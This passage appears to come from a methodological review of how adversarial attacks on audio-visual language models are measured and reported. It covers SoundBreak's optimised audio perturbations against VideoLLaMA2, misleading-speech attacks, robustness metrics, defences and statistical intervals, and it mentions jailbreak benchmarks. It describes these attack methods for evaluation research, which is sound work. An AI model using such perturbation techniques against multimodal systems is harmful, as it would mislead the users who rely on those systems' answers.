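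The added sound must therefore have disrupted the model's use of the picture and the question, which the attack left intact. It may have done so by shifting the model's attention. Under the combined attack, the study's average attention score for the altered sound more than tripled, from 9.01 to 29.23, while the score for the picture fell only slightly, from 15.50 to 13.30. But the encoder attack was almost as successful with a sound score of only 13.55, so an attack can succeed without a large shift in attention.

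A perturbation that left the model unable to use any of the audio might lower its accuracy on AVQA by only about 11 points, so a small drop doesn't show that the model's processing of sound is robust.

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, tested the audio-visual version of VideoLLaMA2 directly, on 1,799 questions from MUSIC-AVQA. After weighting the question types by their frequency in the full test set, the results were:

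| Soundtrack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% |
| Silence | 80.9% |
| Soundtrack of another video | 77.5% |

Silencing the audio lowered accuracy by little more than a point, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop includes zero. Sound made a difference of half a point on audio counting questions (85.5% and 86.0%) but 6.5 points on audio comparisons (62.5% and 69.0%). VideoLLaMA2's training data included about 35,000 MUSIC-AVQA entries, so it may have learned to answer many questions without using the audio.

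The wrong soundtrack lowered accuracy more than silence did, so the model does respond to the content of the audio. Lin found a loss of 4.6 points from an ordinary soundtrack that belonged to another video. In SoundBreak, the seven perturbations prepared on AVQA lowered accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA by a similar amount, 3.0 to 6.4 points, so we don't need optimisation to explain those results. The encoder attack prepared on MUSIC-AVQA is different, because it must have lowered accuracy by at least 52.6 points.

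### Answers from the wording of the question

Some questions can be answered without sound or picture. A model given only the question scores 54.1% on MUSIC-AVQA, partly because of how the dataset was built. In *Look, Listen, and Answer* (2024), Ma, Hu and colleagues pointed out that its 33 question templates use a vocabulary of only 93 words. A model can learn, for example, that "yes" is the usual answer when a question contains "is" and "playing".

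Results by question type show how well a model can score using such patterns. ConvLSTM, a small older network, receives the question and the sound but has no visual encoder, according to You and colleagues. The table compares its scores, as reported by Ma and colleagues, with those of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also receives the picture. The Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores come from *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026).

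| Question type | ConvLSTM, no picture | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, picture and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Audio: counting | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| Audio: comparison | 68.9% | 59.3% |
| Visual: counting | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Visual: location | 54.6% | 84.2% |
| Audio-visual: existence | 82.9% | 75.5% |
| Audio-visual: location | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Audio-visual: counting | 63.0% | 54.2% |
| Audio-visual: comparison | 60.3% | 57.0% |
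| Audio-visual: order in time | 51.6% | 43.1% |

The network that receives no picture does better on six of the nine question types, including all five that are meant to require both streams. It also answers two thirds of the visual counting questions correctly. Sound may help with some of these, because instruments in the picture are often audible, but the network probably also relies on learned answer patterns.

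This habit shows when the correct answer is rare. For MUSIC-AVQA-R, Ma and colleagues classed an answer as rare if it occurred no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* reports that ST-AVQA scores 59.9% on visual counting when the answer is common but 12.9% when it is rare, and that its score on audio-visual counting falls from 48.3% to 8.4%. Not every model has this problem. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports 100.0% on visual counting for common answers and 97.9% for rare ones, and no question type in its results loses more than 2.4 points.

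Writing questions carefully doesn't fully prevent such shortcuts. In *HumMusQA* (2026), a set of human-written, four-option questions about music, a text-only model answered roughly half of the hardest questions correctly. A researcher who assumed chance accuracy (25%) without sound would overestimate how much accuracy an attack on the sound could remove.

A model can reach high clean accuracy without using the audio. If an attack then sharply lowers that accuracy, the damage is real, but we can't conclude that the attack disrupted the model's processing of the audio. The attack may instead have stopped the model from following a learned pattern unrelated to the audio.

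### Accuracy below chance

The combined attack reduces VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA to 3.9%, whereas pure guessing would give 25% accuracy and an attack success rate of about 75%. On 2,000 questions, the model answered about 77 correctly, while guessing would give about 500 correct answers and rarely differ from that by more than 40.

Always choosing the same option wouldn't explain an accuracy of 3.9%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, a model that does this is still right a quarter of the time. The two main remaining possibilities are that the model systematically chooses wrong options or that many of its replies match none of the options. If all its matching replies were random guesses, about 84% of replies would have to match no option to bring accuracy down to 3.9%.

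The first possibility fits one of the attack's six aims, which is to make the correct answer less likely. A perturbation that achieved this could push the model towards the other three options. But the perturbation is the same for every video, so it can't carry information about which answer is correct. It would have to act on what the model computes from the picture and question, steering it away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

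The encoder attack is harder to explain in this way, because it doesn't use the correct answer. Accuracy still falls to 11.0%, also well below chance. A simple explanation would be that the model often replies outside the options, for example because it might describe the strange sound. By the same calculation, about 56% of replies would have to fall outside the options. Wrong options that happen to fit the altered sound could also contribute, since AVQA's annotators tried to write options that would seem plausible from one stream alone.

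Hussain and colleagues report that the model remains confident under the combined attack, with a confidence of 0.85 for wrong answers compared with 0.93 for clean answers. This counts against random guessing between evenly matched options, but it doesn't show whether the model chose an option. Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the words or word fragments in a reply, so a fluent sentence that ignores the options can also score highly.

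Very low accuracy can also occur without an attack. *AVTrustBench* (2025) tested whether models detect that the sound or picture is missing from MUSIC-AVQA items. VideoLLaMA2 scored between 3.0% and 10.7%, depending on the missing stream and the question type. A model that consistently gives a plausible answer instead of indicating that evidence is missing will score poorly on this test, however well it performs otherwise.

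For SoundBreak, counting how often the model chose each option, and how often it chose none, would show what caused the low accuracy. Researchers could also take whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer. If accuracy under attack then rose to about 25%, the attack would have removed the model's information and disrupted its replies. If it stayed near 4%, the attack would be steering the model away from correct answers, which would be more surprising.

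### Scoring short answers

MUSIC-AVQA has no answer options, so a scorer has to decide whether a reply such as "there are two violins" matches the labelled answer "two". Many researchers use another language model for this. *AVCD* (2025), for instance, scores VideoLLaMA2 with a method based on GPT-3.5.

Such a judge can be reliable when answers are short. Lin used Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge and compared 150 of its decisions with those of a human who couldn't see them. All 90 decisions on MUSIC-AVQA matched. On EgoTextVQA, another dataset with open-ended answers, 51 of 60 matched, and in seven of the nine mismatches the judge had rejected a correct answer.

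Choices about testing and scoring can still change the baseline considerably. Qwen2.5-Omni scores 45.7% on MUSIC-AVQA in Kim and Seo's tests and 64.5% in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*. The studies may differ in how they prompt the model, select frames and match answers, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But the gap of about 19 points is larger than any drop SoundBreak reports for perturbations transferred from AVQA to MUSIC-AVQA. Clean and attacked accuracy are comparable only if the researcher measures both in exactly the same way.

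### Descriptions judged by a language model

The results on AVSD, where VideoLLaMA2 describes whole videos, depend most heavily on a judge. The language model gpt-oss-20b judges whether each description is correct by comparing it with human captions, summaries and question-answer pairs about the video. An attack succeeds if the verdict changes from correct to incorrect.

| Attack | Prepared on | S on AVQA | S on AVSD |
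|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | AVQA | 96.03% | 59.48% |
| Audio encoder | AVQA | 89.12% | 57.03% |
| Audio attention | AVQA | 56.21% | 43.85% |
| Vision attention | AVQA | 18.72% | 49.34% |
| Random attention | AVQA | 17.24% | 45.67% |
| Hidden states | AVQA | 15.13% | 41.53% |
| Answer probability | AVQA | 10.27% | 50.43% |
| Answer probability | MUSIC-AVQA | 2.00% | 30.88% |
| Audio encoder | MUSIC-AVQA | 2.30% | 24.55% |
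| Hidden states | MUSIC-AVQA | 2.20% | 21.93% |

The seven attacks prepared on AVQA have success rates of 10% to 96% on AVQA, but 41% to 59% on AVSD. The perturbations prepared on MUSIC-AVQA hardly affect AVQA, yet they succeed on 22% to 31% of AVSD videos. Hussain and colleagues take the AVSD results as evidence that attacks prepared on AVQA transfer reasonably well. The narrow range on AVSD suggests another explanation, that many verdicts there would change after almost any alteration to the sound.

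A description contains many details, and a slight change of wording can add or remove an error. The model's confidence in its AVSD descriptions is only about 0.65 even without an attack, so their wording may change easily, which would change some borderline verdicts. If the judge accepted 60% of descriptions and its two verdicts on each video were independent, it would reject the second description for 40% of the videos whose first description it had accepted. S would then be 40% with no damage from the attack. Two descriptions of the same video will have much in common, however, so the true rate from rewording should be lower.

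The lowest result, 21.93%, is a rough upper limit on how many verdicts change because of harmless rewording, if every added sound changes at least as many verdicts as rewording does. The combined attack is 37.6 points higher, so it probably does damage the descriptions. The weaker attacks are harder to interpret, especially because the captions describe the original video. If the model accurately reports added bells, the judge may mark the description wrong.

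The denominator is uncertain too. Hussain and colleagues refer to a fraction of "samples" when describing the AVSD procedure, which could mean all samples and not only the initially correct ones. If so, the judge must have accepted at least 59.48% of the clean descriptions, because the combined attack can't overturn more acceptances than there were. Their usual definition, which counts only initially correct samples, implies no such minimum. The number of clean descriptions the judge accepted would help settle the question. A second set of descriptions, made after a harmless change to the input such as slightly lower volume, would show how many verdicts change without an attack.

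## Comparing models and defences that start from different baselines

Even when an attack clearly caused a drop in accuracy, the size of the drop is hard to compare between models. A model that starts at 95% loses about a tenth of its accuracy when it drops 10 points, while a model that starts at 29% loses about a third. Researchers can adjust for this in several ways, but different adjustments can rank the same models in different orders. Defences are also hard to compare, because a defence can change a model's clean accuracy as well as its attacked accuracy.

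### Four measures of damage

In the table, C is clean accuracy, A is attacked accuracy and g is the chance level.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, or absolute drop | C − A | How many more questions in 100 the model gets wrong under attack |
| Relative drop | (C − A) / C | The share of its clean accuracy that the model loses |
| Chance-corrected drop | (C − A) / (C − g) | The share of its accuracy above chance that the model loses |
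| Attacked accuracy | A | How often the model is right under attack |

Attacked accuracy matters most to someone choosing a model for a setting where attacks are common, but a model can score well on it just by being good at the task. The other three measures describe what the attack changed.

The guessing model described earlier answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, so its accuracy above chance, C − g, equals k(1 − g). If an attack reduces k to k′, the chance-corrected drop is (k − k′)/k, the proportion of k that the attack removed. An attack that leaves the model guessing on every question therefore gives a chance-corrected drop of 100%, whatever the clean accuracy was.

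The result can exceed 100% if the attack pushes accuracy below chance. For SoundBreak's combined attack on AVQA, it is 91.7/70.6, or 130%.

### Rankings that reverse

The misleading-speech results of Chen and Ghadiyaram show how much the choice of measure matters. These are four of their eight models on MMA-Bench's questions about the picture, where chance is about 2%:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Accuracy drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
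|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88% | 86.93% | 5.95 points | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68% | 63.83% | 12.85 | 17% | 17% |
| ChatBridge | 51.64% | 44.13% | 7.51 | 15% | 15% |
| PandaGPT | 28.75% | 18.54% | 10.21 | 36% | 38% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has a larger accuracy drop than PandaGPT, but PandaGPT's relative drop is twice as large. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also remains far more accurate under attack, so it is the better choice for a user who needs correct answers. It is also more accurate under attack than ChatBridge, although the attack does more damage to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by all three other measures.

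With 49 possible labels, correcting for chance changes little. It matters more on WorldSense, where chance is 25%:

| Model | Accuracy drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32.05 points | 46% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 30.85 | 55% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.61 | 51% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15.39 | 23% | 37% |
| ChatBridge | 2.21 | 7% | 26% |

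The most fragile of the eight models is Gemini 3.7 Flash by accuracy drop, Qwen3-Omni-30B by relative drop and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by chance-corrected drop. Under attack, the two Qwen models' accuracy falls to about chance, but they give the attacker's answer about 60% of the time, so they are not guessing.

ChatBridge looks almost immune by the first two measures but loses a quarter of its margin above chance. That last figure is imprecise because ChatBridge starts only 8.57 points above chance. An error of one point in its accuracy drop would change the chance-corrected drop by about 12 points, compared with about 2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When clean accuracy is close to chance, it is better to say that the test can't measure robustness than to report a ratio.

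In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of a model that looks robust because its baseline is weak. They tested models that recognise events in videos with sound, adding matching disturbances to both streams, such as the sight and sound of rain. Their "absolute robustness" is 1 minus the drop in a model's score, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On AudioSet videos, Wav2CLIP came first of five models with 0.98, because its score fell only from 3.14 to 1.74 out of 100. It came third, with 0.55, on their "relative robustness", which is 1 minus the drop as a fraction of the original score.

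### From corruption error to current practice

Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem several years earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur and simulated weather. Their "relative corruption error" is the rise in a classifier's error rate on the altered photographs, divided by the rise for AlexNet, an early neural network. The division adjusts for how difficult each alteration is, but not for the classifier's own starting accuracy.

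"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" reports that the newer ResNet classifiers made fewer errors than AlexNet on altered photographs, but that altering the photographs raised the error rates of both by about the same amount. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from higher accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each model with others of similar accuracy. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the harder test, but they call the first more robust. To make such comparisons systematic, they used 78 standard models to estimate β(C), the accuracy to expect on the harder test from a model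 with clean accuracy C. A model's "effective robustness" is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

effective robustness = A − β(C).

A model can exceed its expected accuracy and still be less accurate than it was before an intervention. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images, beat the expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on a test that uses neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing each model with the same model before the intervention. Measuring effective robustness also requires results from many models, and the eight that Chen and Ghadiyaram tested would give only a rough estimate of β.

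In research on language models, *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the "performance drop rate" because absolute drops are hard to compare when baselines differ. This rate is the same as the relative drop, and *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) still uses it.

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the performance drop rate for treating gains and losses unequally. A score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 87.5%, but one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a rate of −700%, so a few large gains can dominate an average. The rate is also undefined when the original score is zero, which is common if researchers calculate it separately for each question.

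Averaging relative drops across models has a similar weakness, because dividing by a weak model's low clean accuracy can give that model too much influence. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) avoids this by dividing the sum of all models' drops by the sum of their clean accuracies. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and PandaGPT on MMA-Bench, this gives 22%, whereas the average of their two relative drops is 26%.

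Recent work often reports several of these measures together. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 133 settings of blur, noise and other distortions. They report clean accuracy, drops in points and a new ratio, the drop divided by the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy without the image. At 100%, the model does no better with the distorted image than with no image. They call this ratio "relative corruption error", a name already used for a different formula.

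The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The worst distortion lowers Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 26.3 points on MMBench, a test that relies heavily on the image, and by 7.4 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning. But the image adds 48.2 points on MMBench and only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, so the loss is 55% of the image's contribution on the first test and 104% on the second. MMMU-Pro has ten options per question, and dividing its loss by the model's clean accuracy above 10% chance would instead give 34%. This figure is lower because the model scores 24.4% without the image, so much of its accuracy above chance doesn't depend on the image.

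The 104% figure is uncertain, however. Saxena and colleagues used 532 MMMU-Pro questions, so the drop and the image's contribution each amount to fewer than 40 questions. Bad luck probably also contributed, since this is the worst of 133 results.

For an attack on the soundtrack, the equivalent reference point would be accuracy with the sound removed. This would not have worked well for VideoLLaMA2 on MUSIC-AVQA, because Lin found that silence lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Even the combined attack's modest 5.7-point drop would be almost five times as large.

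### Success rates on different sets of questions

The attack success rate S is also difficult to compare across models. It covers only the questions that a model first answers correctly, so each model's rate comes from a different set of questions. A strong model's set includes hard questions that a weak model's set leaves out.

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and an attack makes any model lose 10% of its correct answers on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones.

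| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions right without the attack | 50 | 50 |
| Hard questions right without the attack | 40 | 10 |
| Easy answers lost | 5 | 5 |
| Hard answers lost | 20 | 5 |
| S | 25/90 = 28% | 10/60 = 17% |

The two models are equally vulnerable on each kind of question, but the strong model looks more vulnerable overall because hard questions make up a larger share of its correct answers.

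One remedy is to compare the models only on questions they all answer correctly without the attack, as Yin and colleagues did with five models. If the strong model also answers the weak model's 10 hard questions correctly, the shared set contains 60 questions, and the attack should make each model get about 10 of them (17%) wrong.

The drawback is that easy questions make up five sixths of the shared set but only half of the full test. A model that answered the whole test correctly would get 30% of it wrong under attack, so the 17% understates the attack's effect on hard questions. Researchers can avoid this by reporting attack success separately for easy and hard questions, as long as they judge difficulty without using the results of the models they are comparing.

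The shared set can't be larger than the set of questions the weakest model answers correctly. With PandaGPT in the comparison, it could contain at most 28.75% of MMA-Bench's questions about the picture. Adding another model later could shrink the set again and change all the earlier models' scores.

A shared set also doesn't remove a weak model's lucky guesses. Under the guessing model, an estimated four fifths or so of PandaGPT's correct answers on WorldSense are luck. Those questions can stay in the set because strong models may know the answers. PandaGPT would then get many of them wrong after any disturbance that made it guess again.

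Selecting questions by a single model's results is riskier. ImageNet-A, one of the image tests that Taori and colleagues examined, contains only images that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Because of this selection, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models.

### Judging a defence

A defence can reduce an attack's success rate by making the model worse. In the extreme case, a model that always picks the first option has an attack success rate of zero, because no attack can change its answer. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a defence has these effects on a model, and no wrong answers become right under attack:

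| | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Attacked accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Accuracy drop | 50 points | 25 points |
| S | 56% | 36% |

With the defence, the accuracy drop halves and S falls by 20 points, but the model answers only 5 more questions in 100 correctly under attack and 20 fewer without one. If the defence had raised attacked accuracy to 45% and left clean accuracy at 90%, S would have been 50%. Most of the fall in S therefore comes from the loss of clean accuracy.

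Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If p is the share of inputs attacked, overall accuracy is 90 − 50p without the defence and 70 − 25p with it. These are equal at p = 0.8, so the defence raises overall accuracy only if more than 80% of inputs are attacked. In general, the break-even share is the loss in clean accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in attacked accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but errors under attack may do more harm.

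Some defences raise both clean and attacked accuracy. In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a still-image question-answering model on ordinary examples, attacked images and reworded questions.

| Test | Original model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.32% | 65.16% |
| Image attack used in training | 30.83% | 44.57% |
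| Stronger image attack | 18.05% | 22.64% |
| Reworded questions | 54.03% | 63.18% |

There is no trade-off here, but the benefit depends on the attack. Attacked accuracy rises by 13.74 points for the attack used in training but by only 4.59 for the stronger attack. The defended model is also still somewhat unstable when questions are reworded. Tang and colleagues report that its accuracy fell by only 2 points, but rewording still changed 18.8% of its answers, down from 36.72%.

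Chen and Ghadiyaram tested a defence against misleading speech by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 998 short AudioSet videos. In each video, a voice named the wrong sound, and the model learned to give the right one. They also fine-tuned a second copy on the same videos without the voice, to separate the effect of the misleading speech from that of extra training. The results on 1,585 WorldSense questions were:

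| Version | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Targeted rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.71% | 24.10% | 60.57% |
| Original with a reminder in the prompt | 49.27% | 24.98% | 58.80% |
| Fine-tuned on clean videos | 49.78% | 25.43% | 58.30% |
| Fine-tuned on attacked videos | 48.58% | 28.08% | 51.99% |

Training on attacked videos lowered the targeted rate from 60.6% to 52.0%. The model answered 63 more questions correctly under attack and two fewer without it, so clean accuracy barely changed. The voice, wording, loudness and repetition of the speech differed between training and testing, so the model hadn't just learned to ignore one recording.

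The defence looks less favourable when compared with the clean-video copy than with the original model. Extra training alone accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the targeted rate and a third of the gain in attacked accuracy. Extra training also raised clean accuracy, so training on attacked videos gave a clean accuracy 1.2 points lower than training on clean ones in this run, and about 0.9 points lower on average over three runs. The break-even share of attacked inputs is about 3% relative to the original model, but 31% relative to the clean-video copy.

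The targeted rate also overstates the improvement in accuracy. Under attack, the clean-video copy gave the attacker's answer to 924 questions. The version trained on attacked videos answered 107 of these differently, 59 correctly and 48 with another wrong answer.

Even with this defence, the model's attacked accuracy is only 3 points above chance. Its chance-corrected drop is 87%, compared with 104% for the original model.

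## What a report of attack results should state

Several of the results above are hard to interpret because a paper left out a count, a control or a sample size. Researchers working on image classifiers had similar problems earlier and developed reporting conventions, most of which were meant to stop people overstating the strength of a defence. A paper that presents an attack is more likely to overstate the damage, so it needs to include some figures that those conventions don't cover.

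### Where the conventions come from

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist of common flaws in tests of defences. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), Carlini and colleagues were concerned that papers often claimed robustness without running common security tests, and that new attacks then quickly broke the defences. They call the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

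One item on the checklist is the model's clean accuracy, included because a defence can lower an attack's success rate simply by making the model worse. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers each item in an appendix added after the checklist came out. The whole entry for clean accuracy is "We reported." Readers can use a checklist to confirm that a paper gives a clean accuracy figure, but not that the figure comes from the same test items as the attacked accuracy.

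A report should also give the success rate at several perturbation sizes, which helps reveal a badly optimised attack. Every perturbation that fits a small limit also fits a larger one, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the limit grows. Hussain and colleagues report that their encoder attack did not improve steadily with size. With a limit of 0.7 it reached 51.89% after 265 passes through the training examples, and with a limit of 1.0 it reached 73.51% after only 209. If success falls as the limit grows, the optimisation has missed a more effective audio perturbation, and the reported rate is only a lower bound on what an attack of that size could achieve.

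Reporting also saves work for other researchers. Carlini and colleagues mention an analysis of defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, in which re-implementing the defences took five times as long as testing them.

Two projects from 2020 built the reporting into software and public rankings. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, released a Python framework with 16 attacks on language models. Each attack has a goal function, which determines what counts as success. The software counts successful, failed and skipped attacks separately, and skips an item if the model already gets it wrong. These counts are enough to work out the main figures:

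- Clean accuracy is (successful + failed) / all items.
- The attack success rate is successful / (successful + failed).
- Attacked accuracy is failed / all items, if skipped items count as wrong.

The counts can't reveal gained answers, because the software never attacks the items on which they could occur.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* to correct evaluations that overstated the strength of defences. They tested more than 120 image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, so that researchers could not choose a weak attack to test their own defence. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench records each model's accuracy with and without AutoAttack.

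These two figures show how much accuracy a defended model loses under attack, but not how much it lost when the defence was added. *VanillaBench* therefore looks up the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. It also uses the best and median accuracies from public rankings, but cautions that the rankings mix architectures, so these accuracies can't isolate the effect of the defence.

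MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has applied the same idea to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to break its safety rules. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable responses without an attack minus the share with one, both overall and for each type of hazard. For text models, MLCommons sets the baseline with 1,200 prompts from twelve risk categories, asked as an ordinary user would ask them. The same evaluators then judge the responses under attack, because changing evaluators could itself create a gap.

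All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than in the baseline test. The convention has continued, since the current version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), still lists the resilience gap among its keywords.

The resilience gap is calculated like an accuracy drop but counts acceptable responses instead of correct ones, so it is also a net figure. For the earlier invented run of 100 questions, TextAttack would count 30 successes, 30 failures and 40 skipped items. RobustBench's two columns would contain 60% and 40%, and the resilience gap would be 20 points. None of these conventions would show the 10 gained answers, and none requires a control perturbation.

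### Uncertainty in a paired comparison

A test uses only some of the questions researchers could have asked, so another sample would give a slightly different accuracy drop. To calculate how much the drop could vary, readers need to know how many answers the attack changed from right to wrong and how many it changed from wrong to right.

Give each question a score of 1 if the attack made a right answer wrong, −1 if it made a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the lost share minus the gained share, L − G, which is the accuracy drop D. The average squared score is L + G, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for N questions

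standard error of D = √[(L + G − D²) / N].

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of D. For SoundBreak's combined attack on MUSIC-AVQA, L is 0.111, G is 0.054 and D is 0.057. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points, so the drop is 5.7 ± 1.8 points.

When clean and attacked accuracy come from the same questions, much of the variation in question difficulty cancels in the difference between them. A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as results from unrelated samples. The standard error is then √[(C(1 − C) + A(1 − A)) / N], which gives an interval of ± 2.6 points here. This interval is too wide because it still includes that variation.

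The next table applies both formulas to SoundBreak and the prompt reminder that Chen and Ghadiyaram tested against misleading speech. They published how many answers the reminder corrected and how many it made wrong. The SoundBreak counts are calculated from its published percentages.

| Comparison | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | Paired interval | Pairing ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
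| Combined attack, AVQA | 2,000 | 1,836 | 1 | −91.8 points | ± 1.2 | ± 1.2 |
| Combined attack, MUSIC-AVQA | 2,000 | 223 | 109 | −5.7 | ± 1.8 | ± 2.6 |
| The same, if there were 265 questions | 265 | 30 | 15 | −5.7 | ± 4.9 | ± 7.1 |
| Reminder, clean videos | 1,585 | 28 | 37 | +0.6 | ± 1.0 | ± 3.5 |
| Reminder, attacked videos | 1,585 | 14 | 28 | +0.9 | ± 0.8 | ± 3.0 |

Pairing helps most when few answers change. On attacked videos, an unpaired interval of ±3 points would be too wide to show the reminder's effect, but the paired comparison gives weak evidence of a small improvement. On clean videos, the reminder may have made no difference.

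The third row matters because SoundBreak's printed percentages on MUSIC-AVQA suggest a sample of about 265 questions, not 2,000. If so, the intervals for three of the seven attacks on that dataset (vision attention, audio attention and hidden states) would include zero. The interval for the combined attack's drop would exclude zero, but it would range from about 1 to 11 points.

When a paper gives only the clean and attacked accuracies, a reader can calculate the narrowest and widest possible intervals for the change. For example, PandaGPT's accuracy on WorldSense fell by 0.08 points under misleading speech. If the test had 1,585 questions and the speech changed almost no answers, the interval is about ±0.1 points. If the speech made hundreds of right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, the interval could be as wide as ±3.8 points. The published accuracies fit both cases,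 so they don't show whether the speech affected few of the model's answers or many.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. This is reasonable for AVQA, which has about one question per video, but less so for MUSIC-AVQA, which has about five. An added sound that disrupts the model on one question about a video may well disrupt it on the others. With five questions per video and a correlation of 0.25 between their scores, the variance doubles and the interval becomes about 40% wider. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole videos instead of single questions.

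### One perturbation is one training run

SoundBreak plays the same optimised sound over every video, so its 96.03% success rate on AVQA is the result for that one sound. The interval calculated from the number of questions is about ± 0.9 points. It covers how the rate might vary on other AVQA questions, but not how it might vary if the researchers repeated the optimisation and got a different sound.

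The second kind of variation could be much larger. Hussain and colleagues fixed the random seeds because success rates are sensitive to initialisation. Fixed seeds let others reproduce the result, but they don't show whether it is typical. By default the perturbation starts from the same recording of bells, but chance still affects the order of the training examples and the combined attack's objective, which includes randomly generated attention patterns as targets.

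Suppose five runs with different seeds gave success rates of 96%, 91%, 88%, 95% and 80%. The average would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about ± 8 points, however many questions each run used. Testing the sound from one run on ten times as many questions would not narrow the interval. The nine runs of the answer-probability attack in SoundBreak can't be used to estimate the variation between seeds, because they also differ in the number of training examples and the length of optimisation.

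Repeating the main result would have added little to the study's compute. Hussain and colleagues report 20 to 25 GPU-hours for a training run and about 2,500 for the whole study, so four more runs of the combined attack would have taken 80 to 100 GPU-hours, or at most 4% of the total.

A real attacker could prepare several sounds and use the strongest, so the average across runs is not always the most relevant figure. A paper can reasonably report the best run if it also gives the number of runs and selects the best one on different questions from those used for the final result. If it uses the same questions for both, some of the best run's advantage will be luck.

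Chen and Ghadiyaram's misleading speech needs no optimisation, but its success rate still varies slightly with the voice and more with the speech software. On WorldSense, the targeted success rate against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B ranged from 59.34% to 62.30% across several voices. On MMA-Bench's questions about sound, the rates with three speech programs were 29.03%, 31.00% and 38.75%, although the researchers did not match the loudness of the speech.

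Their defence does involve training, and they repeated it with three seeds. Attacked accuracy ranged from 28.08% to 28.83% for the versions trained on attacked videos, and from 25.43% to 25.80% for those trained on clean ones. The ranges don't overlap, which is better evidence for the defence than a single pair of runs. For one such pair, the published counts give a difference of 2.6 ± 1.1 points, where the interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

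Repeating an identical test may reveal very little. Chen and Ghadiyaram describe their main figures as averages of three runs. For three of the eight models, all four WorldSense figures equal a whole number of answers out of 1,585, which would be unlikely if the runs had differed. Those runs were probably identical, as they would be for a model that always gives its most probable answer. Where a system's answers do vary between runs, the variation is a useful baseline. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each attack's effect with how often a system changes its answer to a repeated clean input.

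### A minimum record

The next table lists the information a reader needs to check an attack result and what the January 2026 SoundBreak preprint reports for the combined attack on AVQA.

| What to state | Why it matters | Combined attack on AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Different samples can create a false drop | 2,000 for the success rate; sample for the accuracies **not stated** |
| Processing of clean and attacked inputs | A processing step may cause errors of its own | Volume adjustment described for attacked audio; **unclear** for clean audio |
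| Clean and attacked accuracy | They show the baseline and the net damage | 95.6% and 3.9% |
| Lost and gained answers | The drop hides changes that cancel | **Not reported**; figures imply about 1,836 lost and 1 to 3 gained |
| Definition and denominator of success | The same name covers several calculations | 96.03% of initially correct answers |
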